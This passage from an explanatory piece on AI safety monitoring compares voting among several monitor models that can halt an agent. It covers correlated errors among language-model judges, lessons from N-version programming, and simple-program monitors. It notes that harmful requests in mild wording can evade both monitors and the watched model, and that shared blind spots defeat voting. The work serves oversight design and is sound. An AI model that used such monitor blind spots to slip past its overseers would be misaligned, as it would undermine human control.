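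*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that manage cloud servers. When an agent proposes a change, such as opening a firewall, several models review it and cast signed votes. An ordinary program makes the change only after checking that the signatures are valid and the votes satisfy the voting rule. Across 500 test scenarios, voting reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5 percent with a single model to 0.3 percent. The median review time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. But the safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which may be the hardest for monitors to judge.

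*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a coordination language that guarantees agents never get stuck waiting for one another's messages, whatever the models write. The language doesn't guarantee that any model will finish its answer, so a program written in it still needs a time limit.

Monitors can still share their reasoning if the model is kept out of the protocol, and doing so can help. Ruan and colleagues found that a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, answered 43 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly on its own and 79 percent after seeing other agents' answers. The program could let monitors change their votes only toward halting. A monitor that first found nothing wrong could vote to halt after reading A's reasons, but A could not withdraw its vote. The drawback is that one convincing false alarm could spread to the other monitors.

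### Mistakes that monitors share

No message protocol can correct a mistake the monitors share. Suppose A, B and C each miss 10 percent of dangers, and halting the model takes two votes (k = 2). The monitors fail when at least two miss the same danger. If their mistakes are independent, exactly two miss a danger in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 percent of cases and all three in 0.1 percent, so they fail in 2.8 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, they fail in 10 percent, the same as a single monitor.

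Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a missile-defence program written by students at two universities.

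Each version of the program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random cases. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Different programmers sometimes made the same mistake, such as a subtle error in comparing angles that four of them made.

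Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that their result comes from one application and doesn't show that N-version programming is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. Two or more versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three that took the majority result.

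Language models share errors of judgement too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, rather than the one-third expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when different companies had built the models.

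In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 1 means identical errors. Shared errors were 7.7 times as common as they would be among independent judges. By one statistical measure, the three models' votes carried as much information as those of 1.4 independent judges.

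Monitors with the same correlation would lose much of the benefit of voting. The last column below is based on the simplifying assumption that the three monitors vote as a single monitor would in 56 percent of cases and independently in the rest.

| Votes needed to halt (k) | Dangers missed if errors are independent | If errors are identical | If the correlation is 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 5.6% |
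| 2 | 2.8% | 10% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 10% | 17.5% |

The true figures would depend on how the errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues show that two groups of judges can need different voting rules because most members of one group share the same errors, while the other group's errors are concentrated in a few members.

Three copies of one model provide almost no protection against mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. The median estimated correlation between the judgements behind the votes was 1.00 when they sampled the same model repeatedly, and still about 0.6 for open models from different families. Copies remain useful against crashes, since one can vote when another is down.

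Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the majority sometimes overruled a model that had the correct answer.

The earlier rule for choosing the number of monitors, n ≥ 2f + m + 1, assumes that at most m honest monitors miss a danger. If one trick can fool all of them, no number of monitors is enough. The watched model may have the same weakness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) finds that monitors and the model they protect both tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so a harmful request in mild language can get past both.

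Monitors that work in different ways are more promising than monitors from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with one another. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open models raised that to 3.8. But the open models were less accurate. On the same test, the majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

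Some monitors should be simple programs rather than language models. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) examines failures that only a comparison of two runs can reveal, such as a response that leaks another customer's data. In the easiest version of one test, nine language models averaged 60.9 percent, while a 20-line program scored 100 percent. More capable models did not do detectably better, because they lacked information that only a second run could supply. A designer with three language models as monitors might gain more by replacing one with a program that does a second run than by adding a fourth language model that reads the same log.
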